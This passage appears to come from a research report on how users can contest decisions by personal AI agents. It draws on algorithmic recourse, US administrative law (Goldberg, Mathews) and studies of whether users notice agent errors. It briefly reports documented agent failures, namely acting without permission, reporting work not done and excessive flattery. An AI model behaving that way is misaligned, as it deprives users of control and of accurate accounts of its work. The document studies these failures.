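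Freiesleben and colleagues sort these results into levels, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest. The last column applies them to the shopping agent.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence | Shopper's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person | Overruling evidence | She wouldn't endorse "low price comes first" |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't fit the true facts | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity | Many of the receipts were for someone else's shopping |
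| Somewhere contestability | A decision about some similar case is wrong | Counterfactuals or Anchors, plus sound intuition | The agent treats two almost identical shirts differently |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | An estimate for some similar case is off | LIME, plus sound intuition | A better labour record lowers a shirt's score |

A user who finds an oddity like those in the bottom two rows has good reason to look further, but not yet to change her profile, because almost any model makes mistakes somewhere.

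### Evidence that justifies a reversal

A person needs evidence about her own case to get a decision overturned. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of such evidence, and each has a counterpart for personal agents.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as which random numbers to start from, and different choices could have produced a different model that performed just as well. Suppose that 12 of 20 such models would reject an applicant and 8 would approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 8 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This minimum can never exceed 50%, because the smaller group is at most half of the models. A minimum near 50% can show that a decision was close to arbitrary, but by itself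 it can't show that the opposite decision would have been right.

A provider could run the same test on a profile by having several equally good versions of its model infer the user's values from the same chats. If 12 of 20 versions inferred that price came first and 8 inferred something else, the agent ought to ask the user before acting on either conclusion. Agreement would be much less informative, because models with similar training can share the same defaults, as Fell's energy agents seemed to. The shopper's receipts, for example, would probably lead all 20 versions to the same mistaken conclusion.

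Incorrect feature values are errors in the facts the decision relied on. A bank may have an old employment status on file, or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. The applicant has to prove the true value and show that the model would have decided differently with it. If she does both, the bank can't refuse her without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose showing people the data used about them and letting them test a limited number of alternative inputs.

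With a personal agent, such errors can enter at two points. The agent infers a profile from receipts and chats, some of which may be misleading because the user was buying for her mother or sharing an account with a partner. The profile then becomes an input when the agent shops, and the weight of 0.7 on price is itself an incorrect value. Correcting a single value may not be enough, since the agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* could infer features that researchers had removed, such as income, from related ones, including employment and zip code.

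Overruling evidence is relevant information that the original decision left out. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. Such evidence can show that the student is innocent without showing that the detection software misread the exam. Freiesleben and colleagues justify using overruling evidence by the principle that people should form beliefs on all the available evidence, and they prove that giving an ideal model more information does not increase its mistakes on average.

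This is the shopper's best argument, since her receipts are genuine and the inference from them was reasonable. Suppose 25 of the 100 shoppers had a year when money was tight, and only 7 of those 25 would endorse "low price comes first", compared with 73 of the other 75. Once the agent knows who had a bad year, it should leave the statement out for all 25. It will then be wrong about 9 people (the 7 who do put price first and 2 of the other 75) instead of 20. If the shopper also tells the agent what she does care about, it has even less reason to rely on the average.

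Banks struggle to handle this kind of evidence because their models have no input for it, so the applicant ends up negotiating with staff. A personal agent built on a language model can at least read a sentence about a bad year, but may not give it the right weight.

The framework depends on the decision-maker wanting to get the answer right. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. A personal agent should in principle be an easy case, because its purpose is to represent the user. But if the provider earned a commission on the cheaper shirts, it would have a reason to dismiss her evidence.

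### The smallest correction

The mathematics of recourse is still useful if one applies it to the profile and leaves the person alone. Suppose that the shopping agent, with its weights of 0.7 on price, 0.2 on delivery and 0.1 on labour standards, has to choose between two coats:

| | Price | Delivery | Labour standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Coat B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

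Coat A's total is 0.21 higher than Coat B's. If an amount *d* of weight moves from price to labour standards, Coat A loses 0.9*d* on price and gains 0.2*d* on labour, so its total becomes 0.75 − 0.7*d*. Coat B's becomes 0.54 + 0.4*d*. The gap between them is then 0.21 − 1.1*d*, which reaches zero when *d* is about 0.19. With any larger shift, the agent buys Coat B. This is the problem that Ustun and colleagues set out, except that here the weights change instead of the shopper.

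She learns from this figure that the choice wasn't close. Price would have to drop from 0.70 to about 0.51, and labour standards would have to rise from 0.10 to about 0.29, so a small error in the weights can't explain the choice of Coat A. She can also check whether the wrong weights changed the outcome. The weights she would endorse, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, correspond to a *d* of 0.5, which is well past the tipping point. With them, Coat B would have won by 0.74 to 0.40. The wrong weights therefore changed the outcome, which is what someone contesting an incorrect value has to show.

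Coat B's manufacturer couldn't have won this sale by treating its workers better, because a perfect labour record would have raised the coat's total only to 0.55, below Coat A's 0.75.

The smallest correction is a poor repair, though, because it fixes the purchase she complained about but leaves the agent misrepresenting her values. It covers less than two fifths of the distance to the weights she would endorse, and price still has the largest weight. If the provider moved 0.20 of the weight and closed her complaint, the agent would choose Coat B by 0.62 to 0.61. But given the two shirts from the original example, it would still buy Shirt A, whose lead would shrink from 0.23 to 0.01.

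The smallest sufficient change is also fragile. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, under common assumptions, such a change can fail if the person's features differ even slightly from the model's record of them. By definition, it only just crosses the decision threshold. The corrected weights have the same problem. If a small discount raised Coat A's price rating from 0.90 to 0.93, the agent would go back to buying it. With the weights the shopper would endorse, Coat A would lose even with a perfect price rating.

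The calculation also doesn't identify what was wrong. Moving slightly more than 0.525 from price to delivery would make the agent buy Coat B too, because both coats arrive equally fast and price would matter less. The shopper would indeed have got Coat B if she had cared more about quick delivery, but that has nothing to do with her complaint. The smallest correction points towards labour standards here because Coat B has its biggest lead there. If Coat B had an even bigger lead on delivery, the smallest correction would have pointed towards delivery instead, so the answer depends on which coats were on sale as well as on her values.

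A system can recommend the wrong action when the profile it relies on is incomplete. *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $30,000 but doesn't disclose it. The system fills in the average, $66,000, and recommends having one fewer existing loan. That would be enough for someone earning $66,000, but not for her. The researchers propose trying many plausible values for the missing feature and recommending an action that works for most of them. A provider could similarly check whether a correction gives acceptable results under several assumptions about things the user has never mentioned, such as how long she expects a coat to last.

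These calculations all require weights that someone can read and change. If an agent has no such weights, the closest equivalent is to reword the profile or the request and see whether the agent's choice changes. Even when the weights are visible, the shopper should ask for the ones she would endorse and use the smallest correction only to show that the error mattered.

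## What does administrative law require of a fair chance to object?

The shopper can now show that her agent's weights are wrong and that they changed what it bought. She still needs someone to consider that evidence and act on it. Administrative law, the rules on how public agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them, has dealt with this problem for decades. Courts have worked out what a fair chance to object requires and when the burden of a full hearing outweighs its benefit.

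### A hearing before the loss

The central U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), about how New York City stopped welfare payments to people it considered ineligible. A caseworker first discussed the doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed to end the payments, the city sent a letter explaining why, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. She could send this official a written statement but couldn't appear in person or question witnesses. If the official sided with the city, the payments stopped immediately. Only then could she get a full hearing before an independent state officer, and she received back payments if she won.

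The Court ruled that this hearing came too late. Someone whose welfare is cut off has nothing to live on while she waits, and having to find food and rent makes it harder for her to fight the decision. The city therefore had to hear her in person before it stopped paying. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people money it didn't owe them. The majority accepted that the city would probably never get this money back, but thought that cutting off an eligible person was worse.

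A personal agent can apply the same principle by waiting for its user's answer before it acts, but waiting can sometimes do harm. Continuing welfare payments during a dispute protects the recipient, whereas a shopper may run out of food if her agent holds every order until she replies.

### The parts of a fair procedure

People can't object to something they don't know about, so a fair procedure starts with notice. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) uses Australian administrative law as a model for automated systems and describes notice at two points. Good practice is for an agency to warn a person before making a decision that will probably go against her. After deciding, the agency tells her the decision and how to get it reviewed. A personal agent would likewise tell its user about an important action before taking it, and afterwards show her what it did and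 where to complain.

The notice has to give reasons. In *Goldberg*, the Court required decision-makers to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on, though not in a full legal opinion. For the shopper, "Chosen to match your preferences" would not be enough, but she could answer "Chosen because you bought the cheapest option in most of last year's orders" by explaining that money was tight last year. Lyons and colleagues describe a Houston school district that used a scoring system to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them, while the company that designed the system kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this secrecy left them unable to mount a meaningful challenge.

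*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) adds that people need a justification (why the agent's choice was a good one) as well as an explanation (how the agent reached it). The shopper, whose receipts are genuine, mostly disputes the justification.

Somebody then has to listen to her answer. Dignum, Michael and colleagues point out in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that contesting a decision takes more than receiving an explanation. In *Goldberg*, the Court held that a hearing must suit the people who use it. Most welfare recipients couldn't write effectively or get professional help, and in writing they couldn't respond to an official's particular concerns as they could in conversation. This should be easy for a personal agent, which can hold a conversation at any hour.

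But the Court also said that the city couldn't rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against her. Similarly, a personal agent that inferred the wrong values from a year of the shopper's receipts may repeat its mistake if it summarises her objection for a reviewer, so the reviewer should get her own words. She also needs to see the evidence. Welfare recipients won the right to question witnesses and to bring a lawyer, though the city didn't have to provide one. The shopper can't question a receipt as she would a witness, but she can explain what was going on when she bought something.

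The reviewer must be impartial, which in *Goldberg* meant having taken no part in the original decision. A fresh copy of the same model would arguably qualify, but Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as Citron (2008) warns in *Technological Due Process*. Courts look mainly for personal or financial connections to the parties, so they wouldn't disqualify a reviewer for trusting computers too much. Citron recommends training reviewers about this bias and making them explain in detail any reliance on the system's decision. Alfrink and colleagues point out that reviewers also need the authority to change the outcome and access to more information than the system gave them. A support employee who can only read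 the agent's own account of a purchase and offer a voucher lacks both the authority and the information.

Reviewers can't do much without a record. Citron recommends an audit trail that lists the facts and rules behind every "mini-decision" a system makes, and who entered the facts. For the shopping agent, this would include both shirts' ratings, the weights and the receipts behind the weights. The record also has to preserve the versions of the model and profile in use at the time, because both change. Such a log would reveal a great deal about the user's life, which is a reason to let them decide who can see it.

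A decision must also come in time to be useful. New York's rules required a full hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12, but officials didn't keep to these limits. For an agent, the deadline depends on the action. A review of a shirt purchase has to finish before the shop's return window closes, and a review of a vote has to finish before the count.

A successful objection must then lead to a change. In Australia, a tribunal reviewing the merits of a decision can make a new decision, whereas a court reviewing its lawfulness can only order the original decision-maker to decide again. An order to reconsider would do little for the shopper if the same agent weighed the same receipts in the same way. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule that led to it. The shopper would need a refund for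 the shirt and a change in the weights the agent uses.

### How much procedure is enough?

An agent that followed all of these procedures for every small purchase, such as a carton of milk, would be useless. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court said courts should decide how much procedure a case needs by weighing three factors. These are what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the current procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require.

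Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. They told him their plan and let him reply in writing before the payments stopped. He could get a hearing only afterwards, and argued that he should have had it first, as people on welfare do. The Court disagreed. Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so people who lose them may have other income. The decisions rest mainly on medical reports, which officials can assess on paper, and the money for extra hearings might come out of other claimants' benefits. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that after the payments stopped, Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. Back pay, which could take more than a year to arrive, would not have prevented that.

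The two sides also disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Claimants had won 58.6% of appeals against decisions that officials had already reconsidered once. Across all denials of benefits, however, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding cases that officials reversed on reconsideration. A provider's figures would need similar caution. If users overturn 3% of an agent's choices, the other 97% would still include any mistakes that users didn't notice or contest.

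The Court also held that typical cases, not rare exceptions, should determine the procedure. That rule is hard on users with unusual values, because an agent may be wrong about them much more often than about its average user.

### Coffee, an email and a vote

Citron cites Judge Richard Posner's description of the *Mathews* test as minimising the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedure itself. On that reading, a safeguard is worthwhile when

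(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the risk of error without the safeguard, *q* is the risk with it, *L* is the loss from an error and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. The Court didn't assign any numbers, but invented ones show why a single agent needs different procedures for different actions.

Suppose that the shopper's agent chooses the wrong grocery item one time in 20, and that asking her first would reduce this to one time in 100. If a wrong item costs her $2, asking saves an average of 8 cents per item. For a 30-item order, she would have to answer 30 questions to save $2.40, which may be as much work as doing the shopping herself. Grocery errors are also easy to spot, and she can fix most of them in the next order. A receipt and a simple way to complain are enough, except where an error could do serious harm, such as with a food allergy.

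Now suppose her employer asks who will work weekends for extra pay, and the agent drafts an acceptance on the assumption that money matters most to her. If backing out later would do $2,000 worth of damage to her career, the same reduction in risk is worth $80, and reading the draft takes a minute. The risk is probably also higher, since the agent has seen hundreds of her grocery orders but few requests like this one. It should show her the draft and wait for her approval before sending it.

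The formula works less well for a vote. Her housing cooperative, whose residents own the building together, is choosing between two cleaning firms, and the agent would vote for the cheaper one, which pays its cleaners less. One vote in 100 rarely decides anything, so her expected financial loss is close to zero. But members have votes so that they can make such decisions themselves, and she would be supporting the kind of employer she most objects to. Her neighbours have an interest too, because if 30 of the 100 members use agents with the same default towards low prices, the errors won't cancel out and could decide a close vote.

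Past purchases can't show what she thinks about a question she hasn't considered yet, so asking her removes most of the risk of misrepresenting her. Asking also takes little of her time, because the cooperative votes much less often than she buys coffee. The agent should tell her days ahead how it would vote and why, and vote only if she agrees, because other people will rely on the result once the cooperative has counted the votes.

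In *Mathews*, the government paid for the safeguards. With a personal agent, the user pays for many of them in attention, so she should be able to choose stricter or looser ones than these:

| | Grocery order | Email to employer | Cooperative vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receipt afterwards | Draft beforehand | Proposed vote and reasons, days beforehand |
| If she doesn't reply | Order goes ahead | Agent sends nothing | Agent doesn't vote |
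| Record | Item, price and alternatives | Draft, edits and approval | Reasons, approval and the vote cast |
| Outside review | For repeated errors | If the agent sent it without approval | By someone at the cooperative, before the count |
| Remedy | Refund | Correction to the employer | Corrected ballot |

### Applying these rules to automated systems

Citron wrote about government software that made decisions about benefits. When programmers in Colorado turned the state's policies into code, they changed more than 900 rules. The resulting system included a question about whether food stamp applicants were "beggars", which neither federal nor state policy required. If the system refused to treat an applicant as homeless, the applicant couldn't tell whether a worker had recorded a fact wrongly or a programmer had written a rule wrongly.

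In American law, people can get individual hearings about facts specific to them, while agencies consult the public about general rules. Automated systems combine individual facts and general rules, and so do personal agents. The shopper should be able to contest a false line in her profile herself, because it concerns only her. A model's default towards low prices affects every user, so a hearing about one user's case is a poor way to change it. For general faults, Citron recommends testing software on many scenarios before launch and whenever policies change, and letting the public comment on its design.

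Citron also criticized the *Mathews* test for comparing the cost of examining the software with the benefit to one person, although a repair helps everyone whose case the software decides later, at almost no extra cost. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and uncovers a fault that costs each affected user $2 a month. Spending that much for the shopper alone would be absurd, but if the fault affects 50,000 users, the investigation recovers its cost within a week. A complaint about coffee can therefore justify a thorough investigation of the software even when it doesn't justify a hearing.

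Some of this advice assumes software that applies fixed rules. Citron opposed automating decisions that require discretion, but people use language-model agents because they can handle such decisions. An audit trail is also harder to produce for a language model because it has no list of rules to print.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They classify contestation procedures in two ways. A procedure can follow a rule, which spells out in advance what has to happen, or a standard, which someone interprets afterwards. It can also give people only a right to be heard, or a substantive right to a certain result as well. For a personal agent, the four types might look like this:

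| | Procedure only | With a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The provider answers every objection within seven days, with reasons | The provider deletes a value the user rejects within seven days |
| Standard | The provider gives users a fair opportunity to object | The provider keeps profiles reasonably faithful to what users endorse |

Rules work better for large numbers of complaints, because everyone knows what to expect. Standards adapt better to unforeseen cases, but someone has to interpret them, and without an outside reviewer that would be the provider. So users are probably better off with rules until such a reviewer exists. A right to procedure alone is weak protection, since a provider could answer every objection on time, with reasons, and still reject them all.

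*From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes how legal scholars have focused on the right to contest, while design researchers have asked how to build systems that people can contest. Lyons and colleagues connect the two by turning features of Australian law into questions for designers. They ask, for example, who may contest a decision, and whether people can challenge only the result or also the data and rules behind it. Some of these questions are difficult for a personal agent. For example, if it votes against its user's wishes, both the user and the neighbours on the losing side have a reason to object.

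Alfrink and colleagues reviewed earlier research and derived five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, controls for changing its decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine it. They also list six development practices, including quality checks before and after launch and oversight by third parties. Personal agents already have many of the controls and some explanations, but offer little human review. One suggested safeguard that would suit them well is to have an independent second system check the first one's decisions and a person review the cases where they disagree. The shopper could have another company's model compare the proposed vote with her written statement of what she cares about.

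The evidence for this framework is thin. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Contestable Camera Cars* that it draws mostly on theoretical work and that nobody had validated it. They also describe Amsterdam's existing appeal system for parking fines. Cars with cameras read number plates, and if a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, a human inspector checks four photos before the city issues a fine. The driver can see photos on a website and has six weeks to appeal, and a third-party service will object on her behalf for free. Such an appeal system is easier to arrange for parking fines than for value profiles, because a parking dispute concerns only one car in one place at one time.

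### How far the comparison holds

Often, no single decision by a personal agent gives its user good grounds for appeal. If the agent chooses the cheaper coffee every week for a year, it makes 52 small decisions, each defensible. Appeals usually deal with decisions one at a time, so all 52 complaints could fail. It makes more sense to let her contest the profile behind the decisions, and a regular summary of the agent's choices would give her an occasion to do so. For problems that affect many users, Lyons and colleagues suggest audits, which can uncover discrimination that individual appeals might not reveal.

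A hearing before an impartial reviewer is usually excessive, because the agent should be on her side and can just stop buying the coffee if she says she doesn't want it. But good intentions didn't remove the need for review in the benefits cases. The Court in *Goldberg* thought the state, too, had an interest in paying everyone eligible. In *Mathews*, the government didn't send a lawyer to argue against claimants at their hearings, yet many of them still had to appeal to get their benefits back. A personal agent can also make honest mistakes, and its provider may have commercial interests that differ from hers.

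The biggest legal difference is that the constitutional right to due process restricts governments, while most providers are private companies. Unlike someone on welfare, who can't switch governments, a dissatisfied user can switch agents. But a new agent might repeat the mistake, and it couldn't take back an email the old one had sent. Users of open-source agents can also make some repairs themselves, which reduces the need for a hearing. *The Right to Contestation*, by Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, describes contestation as a descendant of repair, which has often let people respond to badly designed products.

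Private companies already handle disputes on a large scale, often because the law requires it. Kaminski and Urban's case studies include disputed credit-card charges, copyright complaints to online platforms and requests to search engines under Europe's "right to be forgotten". In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) called for similar protection against automated scores that put people in the wrong category, much as happened to the shopper. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body, reviews decisions about content on the company's platforms and gives reasons for its rulings.

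These systems show that private companies can run appeals, but not that they run them well. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's 2018 survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content. Some who appealed never got instructions or a reply. Another 245 users hadn't appealed, some because they didn't know how or didn't expect an answer.

Abiri raises the more basic objection that appeals can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company's power to set the rules. This is a serious problem for a model's defaults, which users had no part in choosing, but less so for the value profile, because the user gave the agent its authority so that it would represent her. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, trace the legitimacy of public agencies to people's faith in their expertise. But knowing more about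 coffee than its user doesn't give a personal agent the authority to decide what she values.

Most of the principles therefore apply to personal agents too. Notice, reasons, a record, a deadline and a remedy make sense whether the decision-maker is public or private, and software can make it easier to give notice, provide reasons and keep a record. In most cases, the hearing can be a conversation without lawyers or witnesses. An impartial reviewer is harder to arrange, because review costs money and the provider has to give up some control. But only a few disputes need one, mainly those where a correction has failed or where an employer or neighbours have relied on what the agent did.

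## Do people notice errors and use the means of correction?

People can correct an agent's mistake only if they notice it. The shopper noticed her agent's error because Shirt A arrived in a parcel. Much of what a personal agent does is less visible, and people seldom write the notes it relies on. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues counted. OpenAI's help page at the time told users they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered, but people have no particular reason to look for notes they didn't write.

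### Errors people miss

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure by AI agents, such as acting without permission or reporting work the agent hadn't done. They asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of this sort, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. When the researchers showed people written scenarios instead, every kind was familiar to someone. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated the scenario about excessive flattery had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A provider that waits for complaints will therefore hear about only some of the errors its users have seen.

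The participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Participants were judging scenarios, and many had never experienced the failures they rated. Those who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who merely found it plausible, but this offers only limited reassurance because people can't report failures they missed.

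Nearly half of the participants were software engineers, who can check an agent's work by reading the "diff", a line-by-line record of what the agent changed in the code. One had learned to do this instead of trusting the agent's summary. The shopper can't check her profile this way, because there is no written original of her values to compare it with.

### Twelve people and their energy agents

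Fell's study of household energy provides the most direct evidence on whether people notice that an agent has misread them. The study is small, but Fell compared the agents with their users on questions that had not been used to build the agents.

After correcting their agent's description of them, the 12 participants tested the agent on three invented scenarios. They gave their own answer to each and then read the agent's. If the answers differed greatly, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the scenario again. Sometimes a small revision was enough, but in other cases the agent needed much more specific detail, which risked fitting it to that one scenario. By the end, most participants had seen their agent give roughly the right answers.

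The 12 participants later filled in a survey with five new scenarios, and their agents answered the same questions separately. In the survey, 10 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. None had seen how their agent answered the new scenarios.

On those scenarios, some agents took the same side as their user every time and others almost never did. Only one case had an agent and its user strongly on opposite sides, but milder disagreement was common. The agents never chose "neither", favoured "strongly", and resembled one another much more than the people did. When a question asked for a number, the participants' answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. The agents did best where the participants mostly agreed with one another, but an agent could do well there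 without knowing anything about its user.

An agent could raise the same concern as its user and still decide the other way. One participant opposed a proposal because it had no fail-safes and a sick child might be left unable to get warm. The agent supported the proposal but said it would want strong safeguards. Someone who read only the agent's reasons could easily conclude that it had understood the participant.

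Fell attributes the participants' confidence to an "overtrust engine", meaning that building the agent led them to trust it whether or not that trust was justified. The participants tested few cases, revised the agent until it gave a good answer, and learned nothing about where it would fail. The Barnum effect, the tendency to accept general statements such as vague psychic readings as specifically about oneself, may have contributed. Participants may also have wanted the agent to turn out well because they had helped to make it.

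Some of the agents' answers were also more considerate than the participants' own. One participant wanted households on a social tariff to get the cheaper rate only at certain times, partly because this might discourage them from sitting and watching television all day. The agent pointed out how hard it could be for those households to change when they used power. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

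In that exchange, four participants described an agent's answer as "better" than their own, and some changed their views towards the agent's. This can be useful. One man who had opposed automatic control of appliances realised from his agent's answer that he really objected to control by a third party. But if people adopt their agent's view and then report that the agent represents them well, their rating doesn't show that it had understood them beforehand.

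Most participants were unfamiliar with household energy, and people often answer questions on unfamiliar topics differently from one week to the next. Some mismatches may therefore reflect changes in participants' views rather than errors by the agents. Fell accepts this and doesn't treat the survey answers as the participants' true preferences. Fell's argument relies instead on the pattern across agents, which no participant could see because each dealt with only one agent. Unstable opinions would explain scattered disagreements, but they don't easily explain why every agent that took the opposite side from its user on electric-car charging was in favour.

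The "overtrust engine", the idea that helping to build an agent makes people trust it too much, is still a hypothesis. Fell had no comparison group of people whose agents someone else had built, so the study can't show that helping to build them caused the trust.

### A worse deal that seemed fair

In Project Deal, a market where Claude traded on behalf of Anthropic employees, Anthropic knew which agents were at a disadvantage, so it could check whether their users noticed. It ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same 69 people and with agent instructions based on the same interviews. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody outside the research team knew about the difference.

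Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Between the same two people, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Anthropic then showed the participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four versions. The participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher.

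A split of 17 to 11 could easily arise by chance, but it would also be expected if about six people in ten preferred the Opus results, so the group was too small to show that nobody could tell the difference. Someone might also reasonably prefer the Haiku results for including an item he liked, even at a slightly worse price. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that people didn't notice the difference. These participants could also compare four outcomes side by side, whereas an ordinary user never finds out what another agent would have got for her bike.

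Telling agents to bargain aggressively made little difference. People who did so weren't significantly more likely to sell an item and didn't pay less for what they bought. They sold things for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. A user who thought she got a bad deal because her agent bargained too politely might tell it to be tougher and believe that she had fixed the problem, when she needed a better model.

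Project Deal measured bargaining results, not whether agents had understood anyone's values. The agent that sold the bike for $38 may have understood exactly what its user wanted. But the experiment does show that poor representation is hard to detect from the outcome alone.

### Speaking for someone who isn't there

*Habermolt* reports on a public website of the same name, where agents take part in group discussions of political, social and ethical questions while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text memory that it uses in every discussion. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows enough about her. It writes a short opinion in her name and ranks the candidate statements for the group's shared position. She can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews her about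 the topic before writing anything.

The researchers scored how similar the opinions within a discussion were, with 1 meaning that the software detected no difference in meaning between two texts. Opinions that agents wrote unattended averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that people ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747.

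This fits Fell's observation that the model's own views filled in for the user's. But only 33 opinions in the comparison followed a topic interview, compared with 766 unattended ones, and people who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views. An opinion can also represent its user accurately even if it resembles everyone else's.

Users can edit or withdraw anything the agent has contributed. Because they weren't there when it spoke, the site sends them a weekly email about one of the agent's recent actions. A language model chooses the action by comparing each unreviewed one with the agent's memory and estimating the risk that it misrepresents the user. This catches opinions that differ from the agent's memory, but not ones that repeat a mistake in it. If the shopper's agent had wrongly recorded "puts low price first" in its memory, the model would rate an opinion calling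 for cheaper clothes as low risk.

Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

The researchers also looked at 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong, about half of them after a one-off email pointing to risky-looking actions. Several users toned down what the agent had said, for example by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others added a position the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The site instructs agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words like "however", which may be why people had to put the qualifications back. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the three that didn't, a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave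 up.

When someone revises an opinion, the site has no way to distinguish between her correcting her agent and her changing her mind after reading the group's statement. If the agent was wrong about her, other opinions based on the same note were probably wrong from the start and need correcting too. If she changed her mind, those opinions were accurate when the agent gave them, and rewriting them would misstate what she used to think. *Habermolt* suggests asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". This improvement would be easy to make, although some of Fell's participants might have struggled to say which applied.

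Correcting the memory affects only what the agent says from then on. Its earlier opinions and the rankings that went with them stay as they were. Discussions on the site have no automatic end, and the software works out the group's position from everyone's current rankings, so an old mistake can go on influencing the result. The user has to find and revise each contribution herself, which takes longer the more her agent has done for her. Software can't easily do this for her because the memory is a single block of text, with no record of which sentence led to which opinion. The researchers recommend dividing the memory into separate items, each linked to the contributions it shaped.

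### Lessons from recommendation feeds

Social media and video sites have long let people correct what an algorithm has inferred about them, usually with a button such as "Not interested". A feed learns from behaviour much as a shopping agent does, though it doesn't act in anyone's name. Researchers know more about how people use a feed's controls than an agent's.

The older evidence suggests that few people use the controls they are given. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of platform staff, most of whom said that no more than a few percent of users used such controls, not counting the choice of whom to follow. Prompting people or making the controls easier to find can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold. But if only 1% of users had used a control before, a tenfold increase would still leave 90% not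 using it.

A person also has to know what to change. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that most controls are designed for people who know this, but a user may only feel that something is wrong. One solution is to let people explain in their own words. In a test of *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a film recommender that accepts written requests, participants found this valuable and relied less on ready-made filters. A user can likewise tell a personal agent "that doesn't sound like me" and let it ask what she means. Staff at the 2024 workshop expected AI assistants to help with this but wondered whether people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

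Mozilla concluded in 2022 that YouTube's controls were largely ineffective (Fortune, 2022). *Does This Button Work?* describes the experiment, in which Mozilla gave 22,722 volunteers a button for rejecting videos and randomly divided them into five groups. For four groups, the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". For the fifth it sent nothing, which showed how many bad recommendations people would get anyway. Mozilla also found that people didn't always understand what the controls did, and recommended explaining each one in plain language. YouTube may well have changed since then.

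More recent results from TikTok are better. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created automated accounts that showed an interest in a topic, then copied their viewing histories to new accounts to test different responses from the same starting point. In their first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure is about what an account with no interest in cooking would see. The button therefore worked, at least for users who could find it in the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding a video.

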